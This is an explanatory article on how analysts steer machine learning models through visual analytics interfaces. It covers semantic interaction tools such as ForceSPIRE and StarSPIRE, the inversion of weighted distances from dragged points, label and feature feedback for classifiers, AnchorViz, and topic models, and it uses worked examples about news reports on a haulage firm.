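# Human steering of machine learning in visual analytics: when correcting a model helps analysts and when it misleads them

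## What does it mean to steer a model through a visual interface?

In visual analytics, people analyse data using interactive displays that computational models help to produce. *VILOD* (2025), which presents a tool for labelling images, repeats the usual definition: "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". Analysts use these systems when they have too much material to examine item by item. Many of the systems also let analysts steer the model, which means taking any action that changes what it computes, such as correcting a label, moving a point or adding a constraint.

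An analyst might have 400 news reports on a screen, each shown as a dot. A model has placed reports with similar wording close together. One report about a stolen lorry is far from another about a warehouse fire, but the analyst knows that the same haulage firm owned the lorry and the warehouse. She drags one report beside the other, and the model rearranges the whole map. Other reports that mention the firm move closer to the pair, and a group that had formed around the word "fire" spreads out.

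Software of roughly this kind has existed since 2012, when Endert, Fiaux and North presented a prototype called ForceSPIRE in *Semantic Interaction for Visual Text Analytics*. The analyst moves, highlights, searches and annotates documents as she would anyway, and the program translates those actions into changes to the model's parameters. This approach, semantic interaction, leaves out the sliders and menus that control a model directly. In their demonstration, a computer science student spent 70 minutes on 50 fictional intelligence documents and uncovered the terrorist plot hidden in them. He had pinned some documents to places on the screen that stood for cities, and another group of documents settled between them. That group turned out to be about the rental trucks that linked the cities. The demonstration involved only one person and a puzzle with a known answer, and Endert and colleagues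 wrote that a formal user study was still needed.

### What the analyst is doing

Sensemaking means gathering evidence and organising it until it supports an explanation or a conclusion. The best-known account comes from Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center, who studied intelligence analysts. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the process as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, which later writers often call synthesis, she builds a picture of what happened and revises it until it fits the evidence. She moves constantly between the loops, because a new document can suggest a theory, which can lead her to look for more documents.

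In the haulage firm case, finding the two reports is foraging and connecting them is synthesis. Dragging one report beside the other does some of both, because it puts a hypothesis on the screen and the rearranged map brings up other reports worth reading. Endert and colleagues saw this as the main gain over earlier tools, which they thought supported only one or the other.

*The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the criticism that the two-loop account is still rather linear and follows the stages of the information more closely than the analyst's thinking. The account does little to explain where hypotheses come from. Language models may not follow its stages either. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026), GPT-4, by then an old model, was given ten documents and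 tended to form hypotheses while it was still extracting facts.

The distinction is still worth keeping for steering, because a steered model affects both what the analyst gets to read and how she interprets it. Pirolli was particularly concerned with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A map that rearranges around an analyst's hunch could reinforce that bias or show that the hunch is a poor one.

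### The models behind the display

Analysts mostly steer four kinds of model. A projection is a two-dimensional map of items with many attributes, drawn so that similar items lie close together. Its axes often have no meaning of their own. On the document map in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), for example, users read nearness as similarity and clusters as topics, and a document's position has meaning only in relation to its neighbours. A clustering sorts items by similarity into groups that nobody has named beforehand. A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign items to named categories, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant". A topic model groups documents by sets of words that tend to occur together, so "strike", "union" and "wages" might form one topic. Analysts usually correct a classifier by changing labels. With a topic model, they can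 also adjust the words, as in Utopian, an earlier system that *KeySI* (2026) cites for its feedback on topics and terms.

Classifiers get the most attention. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 systems from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, and found classification in 43.5% of them and clustering in 17.4%.

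A single system often chains several models. *Semantic Interaction for Narrative Map Sensemaking* (Keith-Norambuena, German and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system on 160 articles about the 2021 protests in Cuba. The system first turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then projects the embeddings onto a plane, clusters them, and links the articles into a graph of storylines. The analyst can pin an article, add or remove a link, or group articles. Grouping changes the clusters, while pinning and linking constrain the graph, so actions that feel similar on the screen affect different parts of the system.

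### Where the analyst can intervene

*What you see is what you can change* (Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues, 2017) compares a range of existing systems and develops a useful framework for mapping these entry points. In this framework, data pass through a preparation step into a model, and the model's results go to a display. When the analyst responds to what she sees, the system applies her action to one of the earlier stages, recomputes, and updates the display.

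| Stage | What the analyst can do | On the map of news reports |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Edit, remove or annotate items; add labels | Attach a note with the haulage firm's name to a report that omits it |
| Preparation | Filter, weight or transform attributes | Make the firm's name count for more than the word "fire" |
| Model | Choose another model; set parameters or constraints | Ask for twelve clusters instead of eight; pin a report in place |
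| Display | Explore, or act on items in ways that the system passes back to an earlier stage | Zoom in; drop one report onto another |

The loop can also fail on the analyst's side. Sacha and colleagues use two terms from the design theorist Donald Norman to describe how. A person faces a "gulf of execution" when she does not know how to do what she intends, and a "gulf of evaluation" when she cannot tell what her action did. They warn that an analyst who misreads a result will give poor feedback, which will make the next result worse.

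An action on the screen may also convey less than the analyst means by it. If she links two reports because of the haulage firm, the program receives only the link, without the reason. ForceSPIRE handles a link between two documents by raising the weight of every term they share, so if both reports also mention the police, "police" gains weight too, and reports unrelated to the firm may move closer. There are several mathematical ways to turn a moved point into new weights, and each rests on some guess about what the analyst had in mind.

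### Changing the view and changing the model

An analyst can change a display without steering the model. Zooming, filtering the visible dots or colouring them by date changes what she sees but not the underlying computation. Sacha and colleagues likewise distinguish steering from plain exploration, which helps the analyst understand the display but does not feed back into the model.

All 184 systems in the survey by Xing and colleagues let users navigate the display, but only 60.3% came with reports of users taking concrete actions on the data, the model or its training through the system. For another 12.5%, users acted outside the system, for instance by writing code. For 12%, such actions were only envisaged, and for 15.2%, none were reported. These figures describe tools for people who build or examine machine learning models, because the survey excluded systems that apply a model to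 a problem in another field. The figures may well differ for software used by, for example, news analysts.

The line between view and model is also not always clear. In ForceSPIRE, dragging a document makes the others settle into new positions around it but leaves the weights that define similarity unchanged. Endert and colleagues class this as exploring the model. Dropping the document onto a pinned one raises the weights of the terms they share, which changes how the program compares every pair of documents. Even specialists conflate the two actions. Sacha and colleagues write that ForceSPIRE adapts the term weights when an analyst moves documents closer. Both actions count as steering here because both change a computation, but a plain drag changes only the layout, while a drop changes how similarity is calculated. The analyst may not notice the difference, since the dots move in both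 cases and the two actions look almost the same on screen.

Some newer systems let analysts steer the results without changing the underlying model. In *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026), the analyst groups a few related documents, and the system uses a language-based description of what they share to adjust how it represents documents. This changes the map but not the embedding model or the projection method, so inspecting the model afterwards would not reveal the analyst's influence.

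### Checking a model that someone has steered

An analyst who changes a model will want to know whether it improved. The standard check requires two sets of data. She uses the development set for feedback while she changes the model, and keeps the test set unseen until the final check. With 500 labelled reports, she might work on 400 and set aside the other 100 until she has finished.

The reason for the lock is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its data and so performs worse on new data. If every arson report in the development set comes from one newspaper, a classifier can score well by treating the newspaper's name as a sign of arson, then fail on reports from other sources. Endert and colleagues note in their 2018 survey that machine learning researchers long saw human input during training as a risk for this reason. Letting a user tune a model on the test set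 generally makes it worse on new data, and the user can no longer detect the problem without another unseen set. An interactive display makes this mistake easy, because an analyst who can see the test score may keep adjusting the model until the score rises, which turns the test set into a development set.

A projection or a clustering may have no score to track. According to the same survey, such tasks have only an informal description, which many different formal models could satisfy, and those models are hard to compare. For example, four hundred reports can be grouped by place, by crime or by company, and the correct grouping depends on the analyst's question. Researchers can choose a reference grouping and measure how closely the steered map matches it, as *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* does in simulations, but the result then depends on that choice.

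### Trust, reliance and three separate outcomes

Trust is an attitude towards a system, such as believing that a classifier is dependable. Reliance is acting on the system's output, as an analyst does when she files reports under the classifier's labels without opening them. The two often go together, but an analyst with a deadline may rely on a classifier she does not trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust or reliance matches how often the system is right. If a classifier labels eight reports in ten correctly and the analyst expects eight, her trust is well calibrated. Her trust is too high if she expects ten and too low if she expects five.

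Steering can therefore succeed or fail in three respects: the accuracy of the model, the correctness of the analyst's conclusions, and the calibration of the analyst's trust. Studies seldom measure all three, and their measures can be less informative than they seem. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues, for example, counted the insights their participants reached and asked those who could steer how much they trusted the model. Using both measures is more careful than using one, but readers still cannot tell from a count of insights how many were true. To judge whether trust was calibrated, they would also need to know how often the model was right.

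Sacha and colleagues caution that an analyst and a model can agree and both be wrong. Analysts usually take seeing what they expected on the screen as confirmation. The caution is more important after steering, because the analyst may have made the model match her expectations.

Correcting a model can make it more accurate but leave the analyst trusting it too much and reaching a wrong conclusion, as an invented case with invented numbers shows. The analyst with the haulage firm now has a classifier that marks reports as relevant or irrelevant to a series of warehouse fires. It is right on 70 of 100 unseen reports. She expects about that accuracy, so she also reads the reports it marks as irrelevant. Then she corrects 30 labels, and the classifier improves to 82 out of 100. Having watched it take her corrections, she now believes it is right about 95 times in 100, which is 13 points too high,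 and she stops reading the reports marked irrelevant. They include three about insurance claims by the firm's owner, which the classifier marked wrongly both before and after the corrections. She would have read them earlier, but now she misses them and concludes that a gang set the fires, when it was the owner.

Corrections can also help an analyst while making the model less accurate. Suppose hers had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 64 out of 100 by giving too much weight to the firm's name. That weight would also have moved the three insurance reports into the relevant pile, where she would have read them and identified the owner.

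## How does dragging items on a map change the model behind it?

When an analyst drags one report beside another on the map, the program has to work out which numbers inside the model would have put them that close together, then redraw the map with those numbers. Many systems do this with a weighted distance, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From a move to a set of weights

Suppose the program records two attributes of each news report. The first is the company, coded 0 for the haulage firm and 1 for any other company. The second is the crime, coded 0 for theft and 1 for fire. Four reports cover the combinations:

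- A = (0, 0), a lorry stolen from the firm
- B = (0, 1), a fire at the firm's warehouse
- C = (1, 0), a theft from another company
- D = (1, 1), a fire at another company

To compare two reports, x and y, the program takes their difference on each attribute, squares it, multiplies it by the weight of that attribute and adds up the results:

d²(x, y) = Σ wₐ(xₐ − yₐ)²

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. They start equal, so each is 0.5 here. A and B differ only in the crime, so their squared distance is 0.5. A and D differ in both respects, so theirs is 1.

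Next, the program turns the distances into positions. A common technique, multidimensional scaling, places the points so that distances on the screen match the weighted distances as closely as possible. Statisticians call the remaining mismatch "stress". In this small case the match is perfect, and the four reports form a square with sides about 0.71 long.

Now the analyst drags A towards B and away from C, because she thinks the company matters more than the crime. She drops it where its squared distance is 0.1 to B and 0.9 to C. The program treats A, B and C as the reports her move concerns, holds their new positions fixed and looks for the weights that give the least stress, which is the inverse problem. A and B differ only in the crime, so the weight of the crime must be 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the company. The program then lays out all four reports again.

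| Pair | Differ in | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | Crime | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A–C | Company | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C–D | Crime | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B–D | Company | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A–D | Both | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | Both | 1 | 1 |

Nobody touched D, but it has moved towards C and away from B. The square is now a rectangle of about 0.95 by 0.32, with the firm's two reports at one end and the other companies' reports at the other. The analyst moved one report and the program applied her judgement to the whole collection, which is why people build such systems. But this also moved B and D further apart, and she might have wanted to compare the fires they report.

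Leman, House and colleagues (2013), in *Visual to Parametric Interaction (V2PI)*, described this method in general terms and tried it on 25 American cities. They represented each city with ten real variables, including income, house prices, latitude and longitude, and added 20 columns of random noise. When all the variables had equal weight, the map did not resemble the geography of the United States. They then dragged Seattle, Los Angeles, Houston, Miami and New York to roughly where they belong. Using only those five cities, the program gave longitude a weight of 0.52, latitude 0.47, and the other 28 variables a combined 0.01. On the redrawn map, the cities they had not moved landed close to their true locations.

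The result is impressive, but latitude and longitude were already in the data, and weights cannot produce an arrangement that the attributes do not support. If the analyst suspects that lorries stolen from the firm were used to start fires elsewhere, she may want A beside D. The squared distance between them is the sum of the two weights, which is always 1, so even if she drops A on top of D, they will be as far apart as before once the program redraws the map. *Adding Semantic Information into Data Models by Learning Domain Expertise from User Interaction*, a 2016 paper, identifies this as a general limitation of such systems, which fit the analyst's feedback to the features they already have, such as keywords. If nobody had recorded the company, the analyst could not have given it any weight by dragging items.

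The program can average the new weights with the old ones instead of adopting them in full, as Leman and colleagues do, and let the user decide how much her judgement should count. In the example of the four reports, an even split would give weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and change the map less.

The analyst sees the points move, but only some tools also show her the weights. Leman and colleagues prefer to hide such parameters from users, although they concede that weights are easy to read and would show which variables explain an arrangement. *A Bidirectional Pipeline for Semantic Interaction*, by Dowling, Wenskovitch and colleagues, describes Andromeda, a tool for numerical data that displays the weights. Showing them seems better when the attributes have names. An analyst who sees only the map could mistake the new gap between B and D for a discovery about the fires. Seeing a weight of 0.9 on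 the company would remind her that her own move created the gap.

### Turning highlights, searches and notes into weights

When the items are documents, the attributes are usually keywords, and an analyst does much more with a document than move it. ForceSPIRE, the 2012 prototype, applies a fixed rule for each kind of action instead of solving for the weights.

The program lays out its map as if the documents were objects joined by springs. A spring connects any two documents that share a keyword, and it pulls harder if they share more keywords or if those keywords have higher importance values, which are the program's version of weights. All the documents also repel one another, which keeps them from bunching together. The program sets the initial importance values with a standard formula that favours words frequent in one document and rare in the others.

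When the analyst highlights a phrase, ForceSPIRE raises the value of each keyword in it by 10%. Searching for a term has the same effect on that term. Because all the values must sum to 1, the program takes the increase from the other keywords. A keyword with a value of 0.020 would rise to 0.022 after one highlight and to about 0.052 after ten, if the analyst did nothing else. Keywords that she stops using lose value gradually, although she has never marked them as unimportant. Each highlight or search hit also adds 10% to a document's mass, and heavier documents move more slowly when the map rearranges.

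A note can add an attribute, which dragging cannot do. In the demonstration with the fictional terrorist plot, the student read a document about unnamed "suspicious individuals" and attached a note connecting them with a group called Revolution Now. ForceSPIRE added the group's name to the document's keywords, raised that keyword's value and pulled the document towards others that mentioned the group. The program had extracted 89 keywords at the start and held 128 by the end.

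The analyst sees documents gather around the terms she has been using, and search matches turn green. The display is less helpful for working out how much the values have changed. The undo command restores earlier values and masses, but Endert and colleagues warn that the documents may not return to their earlier positions, so the map can look different even after the old model is restored. The software still has at least one direct control, as Endert's dissertation, *Semantic Interaction for Visual Analytics* (2012), lists an "Entity Viewer" in which users can change keyword weights.

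### When the same weights choose what the analyst reads

ForceSPIRE puts every document on the screen, which limits it to a few hundred. *Multi-Model Semantic Interaction for Text Analytics* (2014), by Bradel, North and colleagues, presented a successor, StarSPIRE, and tested it on collections of up to 10,000 documents. StarSPIRE keeps most documents off the screen and uses one set of keyword weights for both the layout model and a retrieval model that selects which documents to bring in.

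| Action | Effect on the weights in StarSPIRE | Effect on the documents shown |
|---|---|---|
| Drag or pin a document | None | None; the layout rearranges |
| Search for a term | Raises that term | Adds up to 20 |
| Highlight a phrase | Raises its keywords | Adds up to 8 |
| Write a note | Adds its keywords to the document and raises them | Adds up to 8 |
| Overlap two documents | Raises the keywords they share | Adds up to 8 |
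| Enlarge a document | Raises all its keywords | Adds up to 8 |
| Minimise a document | Lowers all its keywords by 25% | Makes similar ones less likely to appear |
| Close a document | Lowers all its keywords by 40% | Removes it |

After an action raises some keyword weights, the program adds up the latest weight changes for the keywords in each hidden document. Documents with a total above zero become candidates. The program ranks the candidates by the sum of their current keyword weights and adds the highest-ranked ones to the screen. It removes documents already on the screen if their relevance falls below a threshold.

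The analyst's latest action therefore determines which documents are eligible, and they are ranked using everything she has done so far. If she highlights "warehouse" after an hour of marking the haulage firm's name, reports that mention both will come first. A colleague who highlights the same word after an hour on insurance fraud will get different reports. Because the score is a sum, the method also favours documents that contain many keywords, regardless of their subject.

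Bradel and colleagues' demonstration shows how much this can shape what an analyst reads. One user worked for about 90 minutes on roughly 1,500 documents about wildlife crime. Of the 145 documents that appeared on her screen, 45 came from searches and 100, more than two-thirds, came from actions such as highlighting.

StarSPIRE shows more of how it works than ForceSPIRE does. More relevant documents appear larger and in stronger colour. When the user selects a document, lines connect it to related documents, and each line is labelled with up to four of the most heavily weighted keywords the two documents share. The user can therefore see why two visible documents are connected, but the display gives her no comparable way to see what the program left out or which of her actions caused the omission.

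Minimising a document is particularly risky. Bradel and colleagues treat it as a sign that the contents are unimportant, at least when there is space to spare on the screen. But people also minimise documents they have finished with. An analyst who reads and minimises two useful reports about the haulage firm would cut the weight of the firm's name to about 56% of its previous value, making further reports about the firm less likely to appear.

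### Closer to what, and in what respect?

A drag can also mean more than one thing. The worked example avoided this problem by assuming that the move concerned only B and C. On a map of 400 reports, any drag takes a report closer to dozens of others and further from dozens more. Wenskovitch and North (2017), in *Observation-Level Interaction with Clustering and Dimension Reduction Algorithms*, discuss this as the "with respect to what" problem. The analyst may be moving the report towards some neighbours, moving it away from others, or just tidying up. Leman and colleagues narrow the possibilities by calculating only with the points the analyst has adjusted, but then a point she deliberately left alone has no influence on the weights.

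Even if the program has identified the reports the analyst has in mind, it still has to infer which of their shared attributes matter, as with the link that also raised the weight of "police". Leman and colleagues had to find 30 weights from the ten distances between five cities, so other sets of weights might have fitted almost as well. More moves can help. If the analyst drags away a report that mentions the police but not the firm, "police" becomes a poorer explanation of the grouping.

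Wenskovitch and North propose using clusters as explicit targets for moves. Their program outlines the clusters, five by default, and changes the weights only when the user moves an item into or out of one. Moving an item within its cluster only rearranges the map. When an item enters a cluster, the program compares it with the cluster's average on each attribute and adjusts the weights according to how similar the two are.

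The demonstration used 49 animals described by 85 attributes. The initial map placed the grizzly bear among the pets, so the user dragged it to the predators. The weight of "fierce" then fell from 1 to 0.437, and the weight of "orange" rose to 1.651. In this system, a low weight is supposed to mark an important attribute. That is the reverse of the example above and hard to reconcile with the distance formula, in which lowering an attribute's weight makes items that differ on it look more alike. Applied to A and B, the rule would lower the weight of the company, which they share, and raise the weight of the crime, pushing A further from the report she had dragged it towards. After the user moved the grizzly bear, the polar bear joined the pets, roughly as one would expect if fierceness now counted for less.

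The user also moved the polar bear to the predators, then moved the otter and the beaver to the aquatic animals. The method produced some sensible side effects, as the zebra joined the large grazers and the walrus joined the aquatic animals without the user moving either. Wenskovitch and North call their rule a heuristic and say they would like to replace it with a true inversion of the layout model.

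Outlines show the user which group her move involved, but not which attributes the program treated as the reason for it. She can also easily miss it when an animal she didn't touch leaves a cluster. Wenskovitch and North suggest making such items flash, but had not yet built this.

### Retraining a neural representation

Weights are informative when they apply to named features such as keywords, but the dimensions of an embedding have no names. *Evaluating Semantic Interaction on Word Embeddings via Simulation* (2020) describes a prototype that applies the same weighted distance to keywords or embeddings, in nearly the same steps. But knowing that dimension 212 now counts for more doesn't help an analyst. *DeepVA* (2020) argues that moving points suits such features better than adjusting them directly, because they are so hard to understand. That is a good reason to let analysts drag points,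 but it also means they can't check how the model changed by reading the weights.

Other systems change the features themselves instead of only reweighting them. *ImageSI* (2024) uses the analyst's moves to fine-tune the pre-trained image network that produces the features. One of its two methods, triplet loss, adjusts the network until an image lies nearer to another from its own group than to one from a different group.

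*Leveraging deep contrastive learning for semantic interaction* describes Z-Explorer, a related system for documents from the early 2020s. The user drags documents into groups and labels the groups. The program then trains a small neural network, with about 200,000 parameters, to turn each document's embedding into a position on the map. It uses contrastive learning, which trains the network on pairs of documents. The target distance is 0 for two documents from the same group and 1 for two from different groups. Sorting twenty reports into four groups of five yields 190 pairs, 40 within groups and 150 between them, so a little sorting produces a fair amount of training data.

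If the network learned only from the distances between pairs of documents, it could swap the left-hand group with the right-hand one, and the user would no longer recognise the map. The designers therefore add a penalty for moving documents away from where she put them, which accounts for half of the total error that training tries to reduce. A quarter comes from the distances between pairs, and the rest from the network's predictions of which group each document belongs to. Training uses the same distance for any two groups, however closely related their subjects are.

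This kind of network can learn arrangements that weights cannot express. For example, it could put A and D together and B and C elsewhere, which no weighting of the company and the crime could do. The network is also harder to inspect. When a new report appears in the "arson" group, the analyst can move it if she disagrees, but she cannot tell from the map whether the network responded to the fire, the town or the newspaper's style, and the network's 200,000 parameters have no names from which she could work it out.

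Systems that use language models may recover some of that legibility, because they describe in words what a group has in common, as in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*. A follow-up, *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (2026), uses a single call to the language model to profile all the groups, instead of querying it about every document. The program embeds each profile, combines it with the average position of the analyst's examples, and shifts other items towards the groups they resemble, leaving some where they are. On 5,000 medical documents, this cut the number of calls by a factor of more than 1,000 while matching the intended grouping about as well overall. An analyst could in principle read such a profile and notice that it describes fires when she meant the firm. She would still have to judge from the map how far the program had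 applied it.

### Editing a narrative map

A narrative map links articles in chronological order into storylines. Because the links are what matter, moving an article a little to the left has no obvious meaning. Keith Norambuena, Mitra and North (2023) therefore let the analyst edit the graph and turn her edits into constraints on an optimisation (*Mixed Multi-Model Semantic Interaction for Graph-based Narrative Visualizations*).

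The program builds the map by linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that obeys a list of rules. It gives every article and every possible link a value, where zero keeps the item off the map. It then makes the weakest link as coherent as it can, subject to rules about the order of events, the size of the map and the range of topics. An edit adds a rule:

- If the analyst removes an article or a link, its value must be zero.
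- If she adds one, its value must be at least a small positive number, 0.05 for an article and 0.01 for a link.
- If she groups several articles, they must all appear and must connect with one another.

Grouping articles also changes deeper parts of the system. The program passes the groups to the projection as labels, which draws their members closer together, and then recalculates the similarities and clusters from which it builds the graph. Removing a link could similarly push the two articles apart in the projection, but Keith Norambuena and colleagues advise against this. They recommend handling each edit at the level closest to the user wherever possible, because deeper changes are harder for users to follow.

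Simple edits are easy to check but have narrow effects. An article the analyst removes stays off every later map, but the edit applies only to that article and does not change the projection, so a similar article can take its place. In a later study by Keith-Norambuena and colleagues, some participants removed articles from sources they considered unreliable. Under this mechanism, those removals would not make the program avoid other articles from the same sources. Grouping has wider effects but is harder to follow, because the analyst works on the graph and sees the change to the projection only as different links, possibly in storylines she never edited.

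The rules also accumulate, so each new map has to satisfy every edit so far, and the optimiser fits the rest of the story around them. Because a model could overfit to a handful of edits, Keith Norambuena and colleagues added a penalty that favours maps with fewer links. After a long session, two articles may be linked because their contents are similar or because the analyst asked for the link earlier and has forgotten.

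## How do analysts correct classifiers and topic models?

When an analyst drags a report across a map, the program has to infer why. Classifiers and topic models accept more explicit corrections, which leave less to infer. The analyst can specify that a report belongs in another category, that a word should not count, or that a rule needs an exception.

### Changing or confirming a label

A label is the least informative kind of correction. When an analyst labels a report, the program adds the report and its label to the training examples and retrains the classifier. It does not store her reason for choosing the label, so retraining treats every word in the report as possible evidence.

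Suppose a classifier learns to sort reports into "arson" and "other" from ten examples of each. Nine of the arson reports and one of the others come from a newspaper called the *Courier*. The classifier scores each word by dividing the share of arson reports that contain it by the share of other reports that do, after adding 1 to each count and 2 to each total so that no share is zero. "Courier" scores 10/12 ÷ 2/12 = 5, which makes it strong evidence of arson. "Match" appears in one arson report and three others, so it scores 0.5. The classifier multiplies the scores of the words in a report and labels the report "arson" if the result is above 1.

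A *Courier* report on a football match contains both words, and its other words score about 1. The total is 2.5, so the program files it under arson. The analyst can change the label or remove "Courier" from the words the classifier uses.

| | "Courier" | "Match" | Football report | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Arson |
| After one changed label | 3.6 | 0.43 | 1.6 | Arson |
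| After three such labels | 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.9 | Other |
| After removing "Courier" instead | Not used | 0.5 | 0.5 | Other |

Relabeling one report is not enough to change how the program classifies it. The analyst would have to relabel two similar reports as well. Removing the word works at once, but it also changes the score of every *Courier* report in the collection, including those she has never opened, and this can cause new errors. For example, a *Courier* report about a real arson, with no other telling words, would still score 2.5 after the three new labels. After the removal it scores 1, and the program files it under "other".

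When an analyst confirms an answer, the system stores the same kind of example as when the analyst changes one. If the analyst confirms that another *Courier* report is about arson, the score of "Courier" rises from 5 to about 5.1. The answer was right, but the classifier now gives slightly more weight to the word "Courier", which is a bad reason for labeling a report as arson.

Labels may also fail because the classifier has no feature to distinguish an item from others. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *AnchorViz* with a small classifier for web pages about cooking, after removing 25 of its 37 features and trimming the rest. It misclassified 943 of 3,691 unlabelled pages. When they gave each of those pages its correct label and retrained the classifier with it, 886 were still misclassified.

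### Choosing which items to label

Some items are more useful to label than others. In active learning, the model selects the items a person labels, usually by uncertainty sampling, which picks those with scores closest to the cut-off. The program still stores only labels, and a label collected this way applies no more broadly than any other. Active learning helps because the analyst spends less time on items the classifier already handles well.

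Uncertainty sampling tends to miss mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. A *Courier* report on a charity fire-walk might score 15 for arson, far above the cut-off of 1, so the method would not pick it for review. In the cooking experiment, 47.8% of the pages it picked were errors, but only 8.7% were errors that a label alone could not fix. Errors of this second kind made up 24% of the whole pool, so random sampling would have found more of them.

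The analyst can choose the items herself, for instance by searching for a word. But she has to think of the word first, which is hard if she doesn't know what the classifier is missing. Suh and colleagues at Microsoft Research built AnchorViz for this situation.

AnchorViz shows items as dots inside a ring. The user places "anchors" on the ring, each standing for a concept that she defines with example pages or a list of words. Every item moves towards the anchors it resembles. If **V**ₖ is the position of anchor k and sₖ is the item's similarity to it, the item's position is:

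position = Σ (sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ) **V**ₖ

With one anchor at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), a page with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 lands at (0.75, 0.25). A page with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 lands at the same point, because the formula divides by the sum of the similarities. The position shows which anchor a page resembles more, but not how closely it resembles either one.

Colour shows the classifier's prediction. Suh and colleagues give the example of a food blogger building a classifier for recipes. He makes an anchor from restaurant menus, which he does not count as recipes, and notices that the classifier has marked some nearby pages as recipes. These pages are from catering firms, a category he had not thought of. He labels them, adds a feature for catering and makes a second anchor to look for more.

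The display can reveal such pages because it does not rely on the classifier's features. In the first version, a page's similarity to an anchor depended on all the words in the page, while the weakened cooking classifier used only 12 words or short phrases. Two pages with the same values for those 12 features could therefore appear far apart on the screen.

Sixteen people each spent about 20 minutes using AnchorViz to look for the cooking classifier's mistakes. The classifier was right on all 309 of its training pages, so those pages did not show where it failed. Participants found 41 errors on average. For errors that labels could not fix, all but one participant had a higher discovery rate than any of the automatic methods. The comparison somewhat favours AnchorViz because the researchers had planted the blind spots and did not retrain the classifier during the study, whereas uncertainty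 sampling normally makes a new selection after each retraining.

In a second study, 14 people built classifiers from scratch, once with AnchorViz and once with uncertainty sampling plus keyword search. With AnchorViz they labelled fewer messages, about 25 versus 36 on one topic and 27 versus 48 on the other, and reached similar accuracy. Suh and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. Only one participant thought of a new concept purely from memory. The others got their ideas from messages they were reading, which supports showing people unfamiliar items. But this version of AnchorViz displayed at most 100 messages and chose the ones the classifier was least sure about, so messages it confidently misclassified might never have appeared.

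### Giving feedback on features

Removing "Courier" is an example of feature feedback, in which an analyst tells a model which inputs should or should not count. The program stores the instruction with the feature. When it retrains the model, it leaves the feature out, changes its weight or adds a new feature, and this affects every item that contains the feature.

Adding a feature can fix errors that labels cannot. In the second AnchorViz study, users could group related words into a single feature, such as "apple, orange, banana" for fruit. An analyst looking for arson in fire reports might group "petrol", "paraffin" and "accelerant". The classifier learns from the labelled reports how strongly the group indicates arson, so she does not have to specify it. If one labelled report mentions only paraffin, the weight learned from it also applies to reports that mention only petrol.

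Removing a feature may achieve less than it seems to. If the *Courier*'s crime reporter signs all her articles, the classifier can use her name as evidence of arson almost as well as it used the newspaper's name. The analyst would have to notice her name and remove it too.

### Correcting the explanation

Some programs show which words led to a prediction. The analyst can then accept the answer and reject the reason, for example by confirming "arson" but marking "Courier" as irrelevant. The program stores the label together with the mark. One way to use both is to add a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

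total error = error on the labels + λ × influence of the marked words

A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy on the labels to avoid the marked words. Analysts can also copy the report several times, replace "Courier" with the names of other newspapers and give every copy the same label, so that the name is no longer a useful clue.

How far the correction reaches depends on the model. In the arson classifier, "Courier" has one score for all reports, so a strong enough penalty on it in one report reduces its influence in all of them, as feature feedback would. In a neural network, a word's influence depends on the words around it, so training may remove the influence of "Courier" in the report the analyst marked but not in others.

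Explanations also let users check whether the model followed their corrections. In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues give the example of people who tell a house-price model to ignore a house's colour. They would rightly be surprised if the model's explanation of a price later included colour. Adherence is the degree to which a model follows users' corrections.

### Editing a rule or a curve

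An analyst can also change part of the model directly. Suppose a classifier contains the rule "if a report mentions a fire and an insurance claim, mark it as arson". If the analyst adds "unless it mentions lightning", the program replaces the old rule and, without needing to retrain, immediately applies the new one to every report that meets its conditions.

Numerical inputs allow a similar edit if the model adds up a separate contribution from each one. The program can draw each contribution as a response curve. For example, a model that rates how suspicious a fire is might add points if the owner had recently increased the insurance. Plotted against days since the increase, the points could be high for the first 30 days, dip around day 40 and rise again, only because two training fires near day 40 were accidents. The analyst can drag the dip up to match the curve on either side, which raises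 the rating of every fire in that range. If the program later refits the curve to the same data, the dip will return unless the program has locked the edit or stored it separately.

Some systems also let analysts edit weights directly. *Transparency in Interactive Feature-based Machine Learning* (Stoffel, 2018) presents a predictive-policing system in which analysts choose the features and weights for clustering places, then compare the clusters that different choices produce. Such comparisons are useful for any direct edit, because the model applies the edit without requiring labelled examples to support it.

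### Refining a topic model

Analysts correct a topic model by changing its topics, since it has no correct labels to restore. They can add words to a topic or remove them, merge two topics, split a topic in two, or remove a document that doesn't belong in a topic.

The standard model, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. One common way to fit it is to go through the collection repeatedly and reassign each occurrence of each word to a topic. The chance of choosing topic t for word w in document d is proportional to:

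(n_dt + α) × (n_wt + β) / N_t

Here n_dt is the number of words in the document already assigned to the topic, n_wt is the number of times the word is already assigned to the topic across the collection, and N_t is the topic's overall size. The priors, α and β, act like imaginary occurrences added to the real ones. A word is therefore more likely to be assigned to topics that are common in its document and already contain the same word.

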